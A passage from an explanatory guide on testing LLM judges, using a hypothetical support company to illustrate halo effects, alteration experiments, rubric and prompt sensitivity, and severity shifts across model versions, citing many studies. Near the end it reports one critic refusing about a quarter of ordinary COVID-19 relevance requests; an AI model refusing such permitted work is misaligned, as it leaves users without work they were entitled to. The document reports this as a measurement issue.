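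These judges may disagree about the Tallyboard answer. A customer in a hurry might be delighted with "Yes. Open Settings and choose Export," while the marketing department might want it to offer further help. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement, so the company should record house style and customer satisfaction separately.

### Rewriting "professional and friendly"

Suppose Tallyboard's house style originally asked for answers that are "professional and friendly". This combines two qualities, and both are impressions. An answer can be professional and cold, and one rater may find an exclamation mark friendly while another finds it unprofessional. The three levels in Tallyboard's rubric are already more specific, but "in plain words" still leaves room for disagreement. The company could replace the phrase with four questions:

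| Part of the style | Question | When it applies | The export answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Does the reply answer the question in its first sentence, not counting a greeting or an acknowledgement? | Always | Yes |
| Professional | Is the reply free of slang, emoji and unexplained technical terms? | Always | Yes |
| Friendly | Does the reply acknowledge the trouble without guessing who caused it? | When the customer reports a problem | Does not apply |
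| Friendly | Does the reply offer further help from Tallyboard? | Always | No |

An answer gets level 3 if every question that applies gets a yes, level 2 if only the offer of help is missing, and level 1 otherwise. So the export answer stays at level 2. The remark about Gridmark doesn't count as an offer of help because the offer must be "from Tallyboard". A greeting is optional here, but a company that wants one can add a question about it.

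Borderline cases will still need rulings. "Give us a shout if you get stuck" offers further help, but one rater might call it slang. Tallyboard should decide such cases once and add them to the rubric as examples, so that the staff and the critic have the same information. Two people who didn't write the questions can then separately label about 50 answers, including enough replies to complaints to test the question about acknowledging trouble. The company should compare their labels question by question.

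Two raters might agree on all four questions and still miss the purpose of the house style. A reply could answer at once, avoid slang and offer help, yet still sound cold and official. Staff should therefore also record, separately from the score, whether they would be happy to send each reply under the company's name. If they keep rejecting replies at level 3, they can look for what those replies have in common and add a fifth question about it. If they disagree about which replies to reject, the company hasn't yet settled on a style that a critic could learn.

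## Experiments that alter the text to see which scores move

A critic may give an answer low scores for both tone and relevance either because both are bad or because one fault lowered both scores. To find out which, researchers can damage one quality of a good text, leave the rest unchanged, and have the critic score both versions. If the critic judges each criterion separately, only the score for the damaged quality falls.

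A fall in the other scores would be a sign of halo. This would be stronger evidence than Thorndike had in 1920, when he found a close link between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. Clever teachers may really speak better, and he couldn't give a teacher a worse voice and collect new ratings of intelligence. A researcher can make that kind of change to a text.

A critic can agree with people even when it bases its verdict on one criterion on a different one. Suppose Tallyboard's assistant finds the wrong help page for 20 of 100 questions, so those answers miss the question and also cite a page that doesn't support them. The other 80 are fine. A critic that judged only relevance and reused that verdict for citations would match people on all 100 answers. The correlation between its two verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because good answers tend to be good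 in several ways and the human verdicts would be just as strongly correlated. But if a researcher deleted "on the paid plan" from a good answer, people would change their citation verdict and this critic wouldn't.

### Eighteen ways to damage a text

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran this experiment on a large scale. They arranged 11 common criteria in a tree, with overall quality at the top. Readability, for example, covers fluency and coherence, and fluency covers grammaticality. Each alteration should lower the scores for the criterion it targets and the broader criteria above it, but no other scores.

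Researchers applied 18 kinds of alteration to 1,000 texts: summaries of news and dialogues, paraphrases, and descriptions of data tables. Simple rules produced four kinds, such as misspelling words or deleting a sentence. GPT-4 produced the other 14 from handwritten examples. GPT-4 had also written or improved 800 of the originals so that they would start near the top score of 5 and have room to fall. In one original summary, Brian advised Josh that other tablets were better than Apple's. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian called Apple the best brand.

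To check that the alterations had the expected effects, 40 annotators compared the original and altered versions of four texts. When they had detailed definitions of the criteria, their pooled judgements matched these effects for 94.4 per cent of the 198 combinations of alteration and criterion. Four texts is a small sample, though, and some of GPT-4's other rewrites may have done more damage than intended.

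The critics were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation. Each request covered one criterion. The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for five of the alterations, with the criterion that each one targeted in bold:

| Alteration | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | No unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
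| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | **0.80** | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | **3.68** | 3.41 |
| Unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | **2.17** |

A perfect critic would have large numbers in bold and zeros almost everywhere else. The 3.41 isn't clearly a mistake, because the annotators thought that conflicting facts also counted as unsupported additions. But conflicting facts also lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, even though its definition included the words "regardless of its content and meaning". Spelling mistakes had less effect on unrelated scores, and GPT-3.5 at least lowered grammaticality far more than coherence in response to them.

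GPT-3.5's scores also changed little after some kinds of damage that should have lowered them. Putting sentences in the wrong order barely changed the coherence score, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by only 0.11. Repetition lowered fluency by only 0.20, but the annotators overlooked it too, even though the definition included it as something to look for.

GPT-4, which judged a fifth of the texts, was more sensitive to the changes. Deleting a sentence lowered its score for overall quality by 0.77, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5, and turning a statement into its opposite lowered it by 1.93, compared with 0.31. But grammatical mistakes and contradictions also affected GPT-4's scores on unrelated criteria more than they affected GPT-3.5's. This is partly to be expected, because a fault can affect other scores only if the model detects it. Prometheus was the worst both at detecting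 faults and at keeping them from affecting unrelated criteria.

Telling the LLM judges to rely only on the stated criterion helped little. The same faults still lowered scores when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so they suspect that the judges penalise bad grammar and contradictions whatever the criterion. Each request covered only one criterion, so scoring criteria in separate calls evidently doesn't guarantee that they are judged independently.

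### Newer critics

Those three critics are long out of date. Newer experiments cover parts of the same question, and the main weakness they report is that judges overlook damage to the text.

In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They measured two rates for seven critics:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

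R = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the critic's verdict changes too

A team needs both S and R, because a critic that always returns the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. An edit can also be harmless for one criterion but not for another. For example, making a formal sentence casual should change the verdict on tone but not the one on evidence.

Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the researchers chose cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or higher, the critics had an S of 0.945 but an R of 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that changed the correct verdict. All seven critics were better at detecting when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain. Deleting "on the paid plan" from the Tallyboard answer does a little of both, so an unchanged citation verdict would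 be poor evidence that the critic had checked the claim carefully.

*MAWILE* (2026) presents a workbench for testing critics, one of which was GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna scored texts on ordered levels, its verdict moved in the right direction after 63 to 65 per cent of damaging edits and changed after about 6 per cent of harmless ones. When it gave pass-or-fail verdicts, the figures were 41 to 55 per cent and under 1 per cent. A pass-or-fail verdict is less likely to change, since a slightly damaged answer may still deserve to pass. These rates don't show whether the damaging edits also changed scores on other criteria.

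The halo effect can raise scores as well as lower them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, use the term "criteria entanglement bias" for a critic giving similar scores on all its criteria. They had a model rewrite texts to exploit this and four other biases without changing the meaning. For creative writing, an attempt counted as successful if the score rose by at least half a point. They report that all six critics, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were susceptible to such biases.

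### Qualities that cannot be changed alone

Some qualities are hard to damage in isolation. To make a summary less relevant, a researcher has to remove an important point or add a trivial one, and either change may also disturb the flow. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, therefore leave the texts alone and look for ones that are naturally uneven, such as a fluent summary with false facts. For each criterion, their measure, CorrGap, works as follows:

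1. Convert the human scores to percentiles. For each text, calculate how far its percentile on this criterion is from its average percentile on the others.
2. Among texts with the same human score on this criterion, put the half with the larger distances in an uneven group and the rest in an even group.
3. In each group, calculate the correlation between the critic's scores and the human scores on this criterion. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

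If other qualities influence a critic's score, it should do worse on the uneven texts. Three open models prompted to analyse and then score the consistency of news summaries had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. FactScore, a method that splits a summary into small facts and checks each against the source, had gaps of 0.05 to 0.06, which could be due to chance.

A mistake by a human rater can make an even text look uneven, so the uneven group may contain more unreliable labels. If it does, a perfect critic would also have a gap. FactScore's small gaps with the same human labels are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

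Li and Chaturvedi found a significant gap in most of their tests, which covered four tasks and included small GPT-5.4 models. The critics' written reasoning sometimes shows how the gap arises. When Llama 3.3 judged a summary's relevance, it wrote that the text was "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence. The dependence between criteria fell when the critics deleted such remarks from their reasoning and scored again. This is fairly direct evidence that the remarks had influenced the scores.

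### Style and the overall verdict

A critic that also gives an overall verdict can let one criterion dominate it. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked critics to compare chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model, both overall and on five criteria. They then correlated the chatbots' overall scores with their scores on each criterion, averaging over four critics:

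| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style may have determined the overall verdict, or the critics may have chosen a winner first and then given it the better style score. To test what determines the verdict, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the highest-scoring chatbot. Blander wording lowered its overall score by 8 per cent, one wrong fact per answer by 13 per cent, heavy compression by 63 per cent and a sarcastic tone by 96 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was the critic and also wrote most of the altered versions, for which it was told to keep the facts.

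A bad tone can sharply lower an overall score even when the content stays the same. The comparison with wrong facts is less fair, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was in one place. The experiment also tracked only the overall score, so it doesn't show whether sarcasm lowered the verdict on correctness. Tallyboard can avoid part of the problem by calculating its total from the four verdicts instead of asking the critic for an overall impression.

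### Correlations among one rater's own scores

Researchers often look for halo by checking how closely a rater's scores on different criteria correlate, without altering any texts. Hu and colleagues found that most of these correlations on the SummEval summaries were clearly higher for GPT-3.5 than for human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts better than GPT-3.5 did, but seemed to confuse the criteria more. According to Li and Chaturvedi, Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that an LLM's scores on one criterion can follow human scores on a different criterion more closely than human scores on the same one.

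People mix criteria too, especially without training. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared experts, crowd workers and two open models on the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of the four criteria, as if the two criteria were two raters. A high value means that a rater gave both criteria much the same scores:

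| Rater | Average alpha over six pairs | Average size, ignoring signs | Highest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | Coherence with relevance, 0.52; consistency with fluency, 0.43 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | All six between 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | Coherence with fluency, 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | None above 0.28 |

The crowd workers scored the four criteria almost as if they were a single quality. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the two critics separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. For example, Gemma's alpha for consistency with fluency was −0.42.

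Alpha is awkward here because it also falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. Suppose a critic scores half of a large set of texts 2 for coherence and 4 for fluency, and the other half 3 and 5. The correlation between the two scores is 1, but alpha is −0.6. The experts gave 86 per cent of the summaries a 5 for fluency and also gave high scores for consistency, which may be why those two criteria appear as a pair. Both critics scored fluency much lower. The low average alphas therefore neither rule out halo nor contradict the high correlations that Hu and colleagues found with older models.

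Haldar and colleagues also looked in the critics' internal states for features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated well, or more often on those rated badly. For the same criterion, the features found in two random halves of the data overlapped by 86 per cent for Gemma and 83 per cent for Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap was only 62 per cent for Gemma and 40 per cent for Qwen. But the researchers chose the features using the experts' ratings, which differ between criteria, so the sets might have differed even if the critics had ignored the criterion in the prompt.

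Correlations are more informative when people and critics score the same texts and researchers compare the corresponding correlations, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, did not find credibly more halo in critics than in trained raters when both used the same scoring scheme, so high correlations needn't mean that critics are worse than people.

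### An alteration test for Tallyboard

The export answer is a poor starting point for a test because it already fails on competitors, so no edit can lower that verdict. Tallyboard should start with a good version: "Yes. Open Settings and choose Export; on the paid plan it handles up to 10,000 rows. Tell us if you'd like help setting it up." The citation follows the claim about rows, as before. This version passes on relevance and competitors, has full support and gets level 3 for tone.

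A rude version with the same facts might read: "Yes, obviously. Open Settings and choose Export, if you can manage that. On the paid plan it handles up to 10,000 rows. Tell us if you'd like help setting it up, since you clearly need it."

By the company's written rules, this still gets level 3. It answers in the first sentence, contains no slang, emoji or unexplained terms, and offers further help. A critic that left the tone score unchanged would be following the rubric, and the fault would lie with the company. Tallyboard first has to add a question such as "Is the reply free of mockery and blame?" With that question in place, the rude version drops to level 1. These are the verdicts to expect from this and four other alterations:

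| Alteration to the good version | Relevance | Tone | Citation | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add mockery | Pass | **3 to 1** | Full | Pass |
| Delete "on the paid plan" | Pass | 3 | **Full to partial** | Pass |
| Add "Gridmark can do this too." | Pass | 3 | Full | **Pass to fail** |
| Change the user's question to one about importing | **Pass to fail** | **3 to 1** | Full | Pass |
| Reword without changing the meaning or style | Pass | 3 | Full | Pass |

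Changing the question affects both the relevance and tone verdicts because one tone item is whether the reply answers the question in its first sentence. Under this rubric, making an answer irrelevant also lowers its tone score, so a fall in both scores isn't evidence of halo. The company may want to move that item out of the tone criterion.

The harmless rewording shows how often verdicts change for no good reason. Suppose Tallyboard makes all five alterations to 200 good answers, and the citation verdict drops for 30 of the rude versions (15%) and 8 of the harmlessly reworded ones (4%). The spill-over from tone is then 11 percentage points. The margin of error is about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

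Staff need to check the altered answers, since a model asked to make an answer rude may also drop a step or change a number. Staff may be prone to the halo effect too, and an insulting answer could make them stricter about its citation. They can prevent this by labeling the citation with only the claim and the source in front of them. The company could also give its critic only the claim and the source, so that mockery elsewhere in the answer can't influence the citation verdict.

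A critic that passes this test may still grade too harshly or too leniently, so the company also needs ordinary answers labeled by people. Open mockery is much easier to detect than the faults a support assistant is likely to have, so the test should include milder versions, such as a correct reply to an upset customer that ignores the complaint. People should decide whether the tone verdict ought to change in these cases.

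## Experiments that alter the rubric, the prompt or the judge model

The same answer can get a different verdict after someone rewords the rubric, merges several judge calls into one or moves to a new version of the judge model. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the answers fixed and changing the rubric, the prompt or the judge model.

### Merged calls, examples and context

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judge texts that people had already scored. Some were school essays on three topics, with an overall score and scores for four or five criteria. The others were 250 answers by language models to 50 instructions. Experts had rated each answer from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction.

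The critics judged the criteria in a whole-rubric call, in per-criterion calls, and in per-criterion calls with three scored examples and, where available, some background on the task. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the human scores for some of the criteria:

| Texts and criterion | GPT-4o: one call | GPT-4o: separate calls | GPT-4o: separate, with examples | Llama: one call | Llama: separate calls | Llama: separate, with examples |
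|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays: organization | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Argumentative essays: word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Essays about a story: content | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Essays about a story: language | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.621 |
| Instruction-following: all questions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

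Adding examples and context significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. For Llama, they helped significantly on two criteria and hurt on three: the organization, word choice and sentence fluency of the argumentative essays. GPT-4o started lower, and the additions brought it to within about 0.02 of Llama's agreement without them on every essay criterion. Noise in the human scores may have kept both models from going much higher. The examples and context were added together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped GPT-4o or hurt Llama.

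Examples did not significantly help either model on the instruction-following answers. Each of those instructions has its own questions, so the examples covered different questions from the ones the critic had to answer.

Llama did significantly better with separate calls than with one call on 11 of the 13 essay criteria and never did significantly worse. For GPT-4o, separate calls were better on six and worse on four. In the two sets of essays about a reading passage, GPT-4o's single call did relatively well on the criteria listed first and badly on the later ones. The order never changed, so the cause could be position, or the later criteria could suffer more from merging wherever they are listed. On the instruction-following answers, both models did much worse when the questions were merged because they answered "yes" far too often.

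The examples may also have encouraged halo, because each example essay had the same level (high, medium or low) on every criterion. With these examples, GPT-4o's scores on the separate criteria agreed more closely with its own overall scores (for the argumentative essays, tau rose from 0.756 to 0.839). Huynh and colleagues interpret this as a more consistent understanding of essay quality, but the examples could also have led GPT-4o to score good essays high on every criterion. Tallyboard should therefore include uneven examples, such as the export answer, which is relevant but breaks the competitor rule.

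### Severity behind similar correlations

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, examines critics in the way that testing researchers examine human graders. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analyses before collecting the data. Twelve critics from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them scored 1,400 English essays by school students. Each critic scored every essay three times. ENEM has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, for a total of 1,000. These are the results for half of the critics, with severity as the average difference from the human total:

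| Critic | Severity, points | Correlation with people | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but severity differed by up to 219 points. That is about 44 points per criterion, more than the 40 points between adjacent levels. Kappa is also a poor guide to differences in severity, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same kappa but average scores 91 points apart.

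The human ENEM scores are a weak standard because they come from essay-correction websites that don't identify the graders. If those graders were lenient, Sonnet 4.6 would look too severe, but the 219-point gap between critics would stay the same. Each English essay had two trained raters, whose averages differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the critics' averages differed by 15 to 33 per cent. A range over eleven critics tends to be wider than a gap between two people, but even the standard deviation was 8 to 15 times as large.

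Severity also depended on the rubric and the texts. Llama 3.3 was lenient on ENEM but scored the English essays well below the trained raters. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the critics stayed in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau of 0.89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). On ENEM, asking for one overall score instead of five changed some critics' severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. Tallyboard therefore can't correct for a model's severity by subtracting a published value.

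Measuring a critic's offset on your own labelled answers solves only part of the problem. In a test added after registration, Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each critic's average. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong. Averaging repeated scores from one critic made them steadier but didn't remove its bias.

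### Halo in separate calls and in trained raters

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first estimated how good each essay was. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying graders, gives the odds of level k over the level below it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

where θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τₖ the difficulty of reaching that level. (The full model has another term for repeated scoring.) The model predicts a score for each criterion, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores is the residual. If a critic gives an essay more than predicted on grammar and also on argument, structure and the rest, the residuals correlate. Halo is the average of these correlations.

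Six of the cheaper critics scored 125 essays again with a separate call for each criterion. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This fairly directly supports the argument for separate calls, though Sunkavalli added the test after registration and calls it exploratory. The test didn't measure agreement with people, and GPT-4o's mixed results on the school essays suggest that separate calls don't always improve it.

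It is unclear whether critics show more halo than trained raters, because the result changed with the method. The registered comparison was between the critics' ENEM scores and trained raters' scores on two sets of the English essays. The critics' average halo was 0.26. The trained raters had almost none on one set (0.00 to 0.07) and 0.26 on the other. The critics' average exceeded the raters' pooled average by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10, but the two groups had judged different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

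Sunkavalli then had the critics score the same English essays on the same criteria as the raters and fitted one model to all the scores. This reversed the result:

| Essay set | Critics, median halo | Critics, range | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The raters' halo was far higher than in the first comparison, although their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because the joint model estimated each essay's quality from the scores of many critics and only two raters. If the raters valued something in an essay that most critics missed, their residuals would rise on every criterion, and the model would count this as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the raters, as the first may have been to the critics. Sunkavalli ordered the second comparison only after seeing the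 first result, and considers the question unresolved until someone registers and runs a matched comparison.

### New versions of the same model

The audit includes five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, all on the ENEM essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
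| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

Every change of model shifted the average score by more than chance would explain, and the direction varied, even within the Sonnet family. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups whose pupils wrote equally well, scores would drop by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even though the correlation with human judgments would rise slightly.

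Kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. A team that monitors kappa might therefore notice an update, but it couldn't tell from kappa whether the new critic was harsher or more lenient.

A cheaper check is to keep a fixed set of essays, score them with both versions and run a paired t-test on the differences. In simulations with 20 essays, this detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time, with false alarms in about 5 per cent of tests. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. For a shift of size d and differences with a standard deviation s, a team needs roughly

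n = (2.8s / d)²

texts to detect the shift 80 per cent of the time. If the differences in Tallyboard's tone scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 levels and the company wanted to detect a shift of 0.2 levels, it would need 49 answers. The check needs no new human labels, but it also can't detect errors that cancel out. If ten answers rose by a level and ten others fell by one, the average would stay the same.

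A company needs to score its fixed set with the old version of the judge model while that version is still available. During the audit, the provider of Sonnet 4 cut off Sunkavalli's access to it before the English essays were scored. A company that waits until a new version is announced may have too little time left to finish the scoring.

### From student essays to support answers

These effects were measured on student essays, and their sizes probably don't carry over to LLM answers. A support answer may be three sentences long, and checking its citation requires a source that an essay grader never needs. The audit's critics also had to reply with bare scores in at most 100 tokens, so they couldn't reason in writing first. An offset of 189 points out of 1,000 has no equivalent on a pass-or-fail criterion, where a judge that is too severe fails good answers and one that is too lenient passes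 bad ones.

The procedure should carry over, because it needs only texts, human labels and a fixed set to score again. Large differences in severity between critics are also likely to recur, since Rao and Callison-Burch found them on dialogues and assistant replies as well as essays. There is less evidence on halo from separate calls. Tallyboard could test this by judging 100 answers with a separate call for each criterion and again with one call for all criteria, then comparing the correlations between criteria.

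### Rewording the instruction

A critic may also change its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 critics 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. One version might ask "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?" Critics can give different verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so each one also judged every item twice with the same wording. The cost of rewording is the resulting drop in agreement:

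| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

More than half of the loss on coherence disappears when the five levels are reduced to two. Most changed ratings moved by only one level, which has little effect on an average but can decide whether an answer passes. The judge models also varied widely in stability. Llama 3.1 8B always gave the same coherence rating when the prompt was identical, but only 67 per cent of the time when it was reworded. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 90 and 84 per cent. Size didn't predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

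The subtraction has a trap, because randomness can hide an effect of wording. Suppose a critic passes an answer 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 70 per cent with another. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability 0.82 or 0.58, depending on the wording, which averages 0.70. The measured cost is only 4 points, even though rewording lowered the pass rate by 20. A critic with no randomness that switched from pass to fail on 20 per cent of answers would show the full 20 points. In general, if the critic gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the cost for one item is

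½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside results in which a critic repeated its own ratings less than 90 per cent of the time. The way a critic is accessed can bring it below that limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8 per cent of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4 per cent when an agent program submitted the items in batches of fifty. With the agent program, the apparent loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the critic was much less reliable.

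The pairs of instructions look equivalent, but no independent person or model checked that they are. The 25 critics come from only eight developers, and related models may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, the researchers could show a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual correctness. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which, among other faults, the correct candidate always came first, so a critic that always answered "A" looked perfect.

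Critics sometimes returned no verdict. The relevance passages were about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.9 per cent of 1,000 requests, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. Another 16.8 per cent of Sonnet's replies contained no readable verdict. A program that counted both as formatting errors would report a failure rate of 41.7 per cent and mislead its developers about the cause. Dropping the refusals would also distort the results, because rewording can change which items a critic refuses. Tallyboard should record refusals separately from "cannot assess", especially if customers write about fraud or self-harm.

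### Reversing the scale

Numbered levels raise the question of whether the critic follows the descriptions or prefers certain numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They converted a reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s. A critic that followed only the descriptions would end up with the same score either way, apart from random variation. These are the results for four of the seven critics on the SummEval summaries:

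| Critic | Same score with the same scale | Same score with the reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale explains most of Gemma's score changes, because Gemma nearly always repeats its scores when the scale stays the same. GPT-5.4 changes many scores even without the reversal, although the two models look about equally robust in the middle column. Across five datasets, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of critic and dataset.

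On SummEval, six of the seven critics were affected most on coherence or relevance and least on consistency with the article. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest loss on consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest that a critic relies less on the numbers when it can check the text against a source. This explanation is incomplete, because on another dataset safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

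A reversed scale is also unusual, and a critic may make mistakes with it because higher is better in most of the ratings in its training data. The test shows that the numbers influence the score, but not that the scores on a normal scale are wrong.

Averaging the scores from both directions raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but it used two calls instead of one. Kim and colleagues therefore compared it with averaging two normal or two reversed scores for four of the critics. Mixing the directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 combinations. On one set of paired responses, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 points more accurate than the average of two normal scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than the average of two reversed ones, so most of that gain seems to have come from the reversed scale itself.

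For the tone criterion, Tallyboard could have the critic return a short description of the level instead of a number, and a program could then convert the description into a score. The citation criterion already uses words. None of the experiments tested whether words work better than numbers, so the company should check both forms against its human labels.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even trivial edits to a prompt can affect some criteria more than others. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models the original prompt for each criterion and three variants, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Their graded response model assumes that text j has a hidden quality θⱼ and gets at least level k with probability

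P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θⱼ − βₖ)))

Each version of the prompt has its own thresholds βₖ and its own α, which describes how sharply it separates good texts from bad ones. For each version, the researchers measured how much the estimated quality varied among texts with the same score. They then compared this spread across the four versions, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value of 0.10 or less counts as consistent. The two GPT-4o models gave almost opposite results on the news summaries:

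| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.06 |

No model was stable on every criterion. Switching from GPT-4o to the cheaper version would make coherence scores more stable by this measure and consistency scores far less stable. But the measure doesn't detect changes in severity. If a typo made the critic score every text exactly one level lower, the same texts would still share a score, and the result would be 0, which indicates perfect stability.

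Choi and colleagues also estimated reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't measurement error. On one set of chatbot replies, all seven models had values between 0.34 and 0.53 for understandability, below the usual minimum of 0.7. They attribute such low values to basic limits of the model. However, understandability was judged with a single yes-or-no answer, which gives little information about differences in quality. As with KR-20, a low value can also mean that the texts hardly differed.

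More detailed instructions often made the critics more consistent. For naturalness, GPT-4o's value fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt and to 0.01 when it also reasoned in writing. For coherence, Llama 4 Scout improved from 0.33 to 0.25 with the detailed prompt but worsened to 0.53 when it also reasoned in writing. Replacing a three-level scale with a five-level one raised reliability, but seven levels did not consistently raise it further. With more levels, rewording the prompt is also more likely to change the score, as it did for the coherence ratings in *JudgeSense*. Three levels are a reasonable choice for Tallyboard's tone criterion unless staff can describe five that they can tell apart.

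### What to check again after a change

How much a team must repeat depends on what it changed:

| Change | What can move | What Tallyboard should run again |
|---|---|---|
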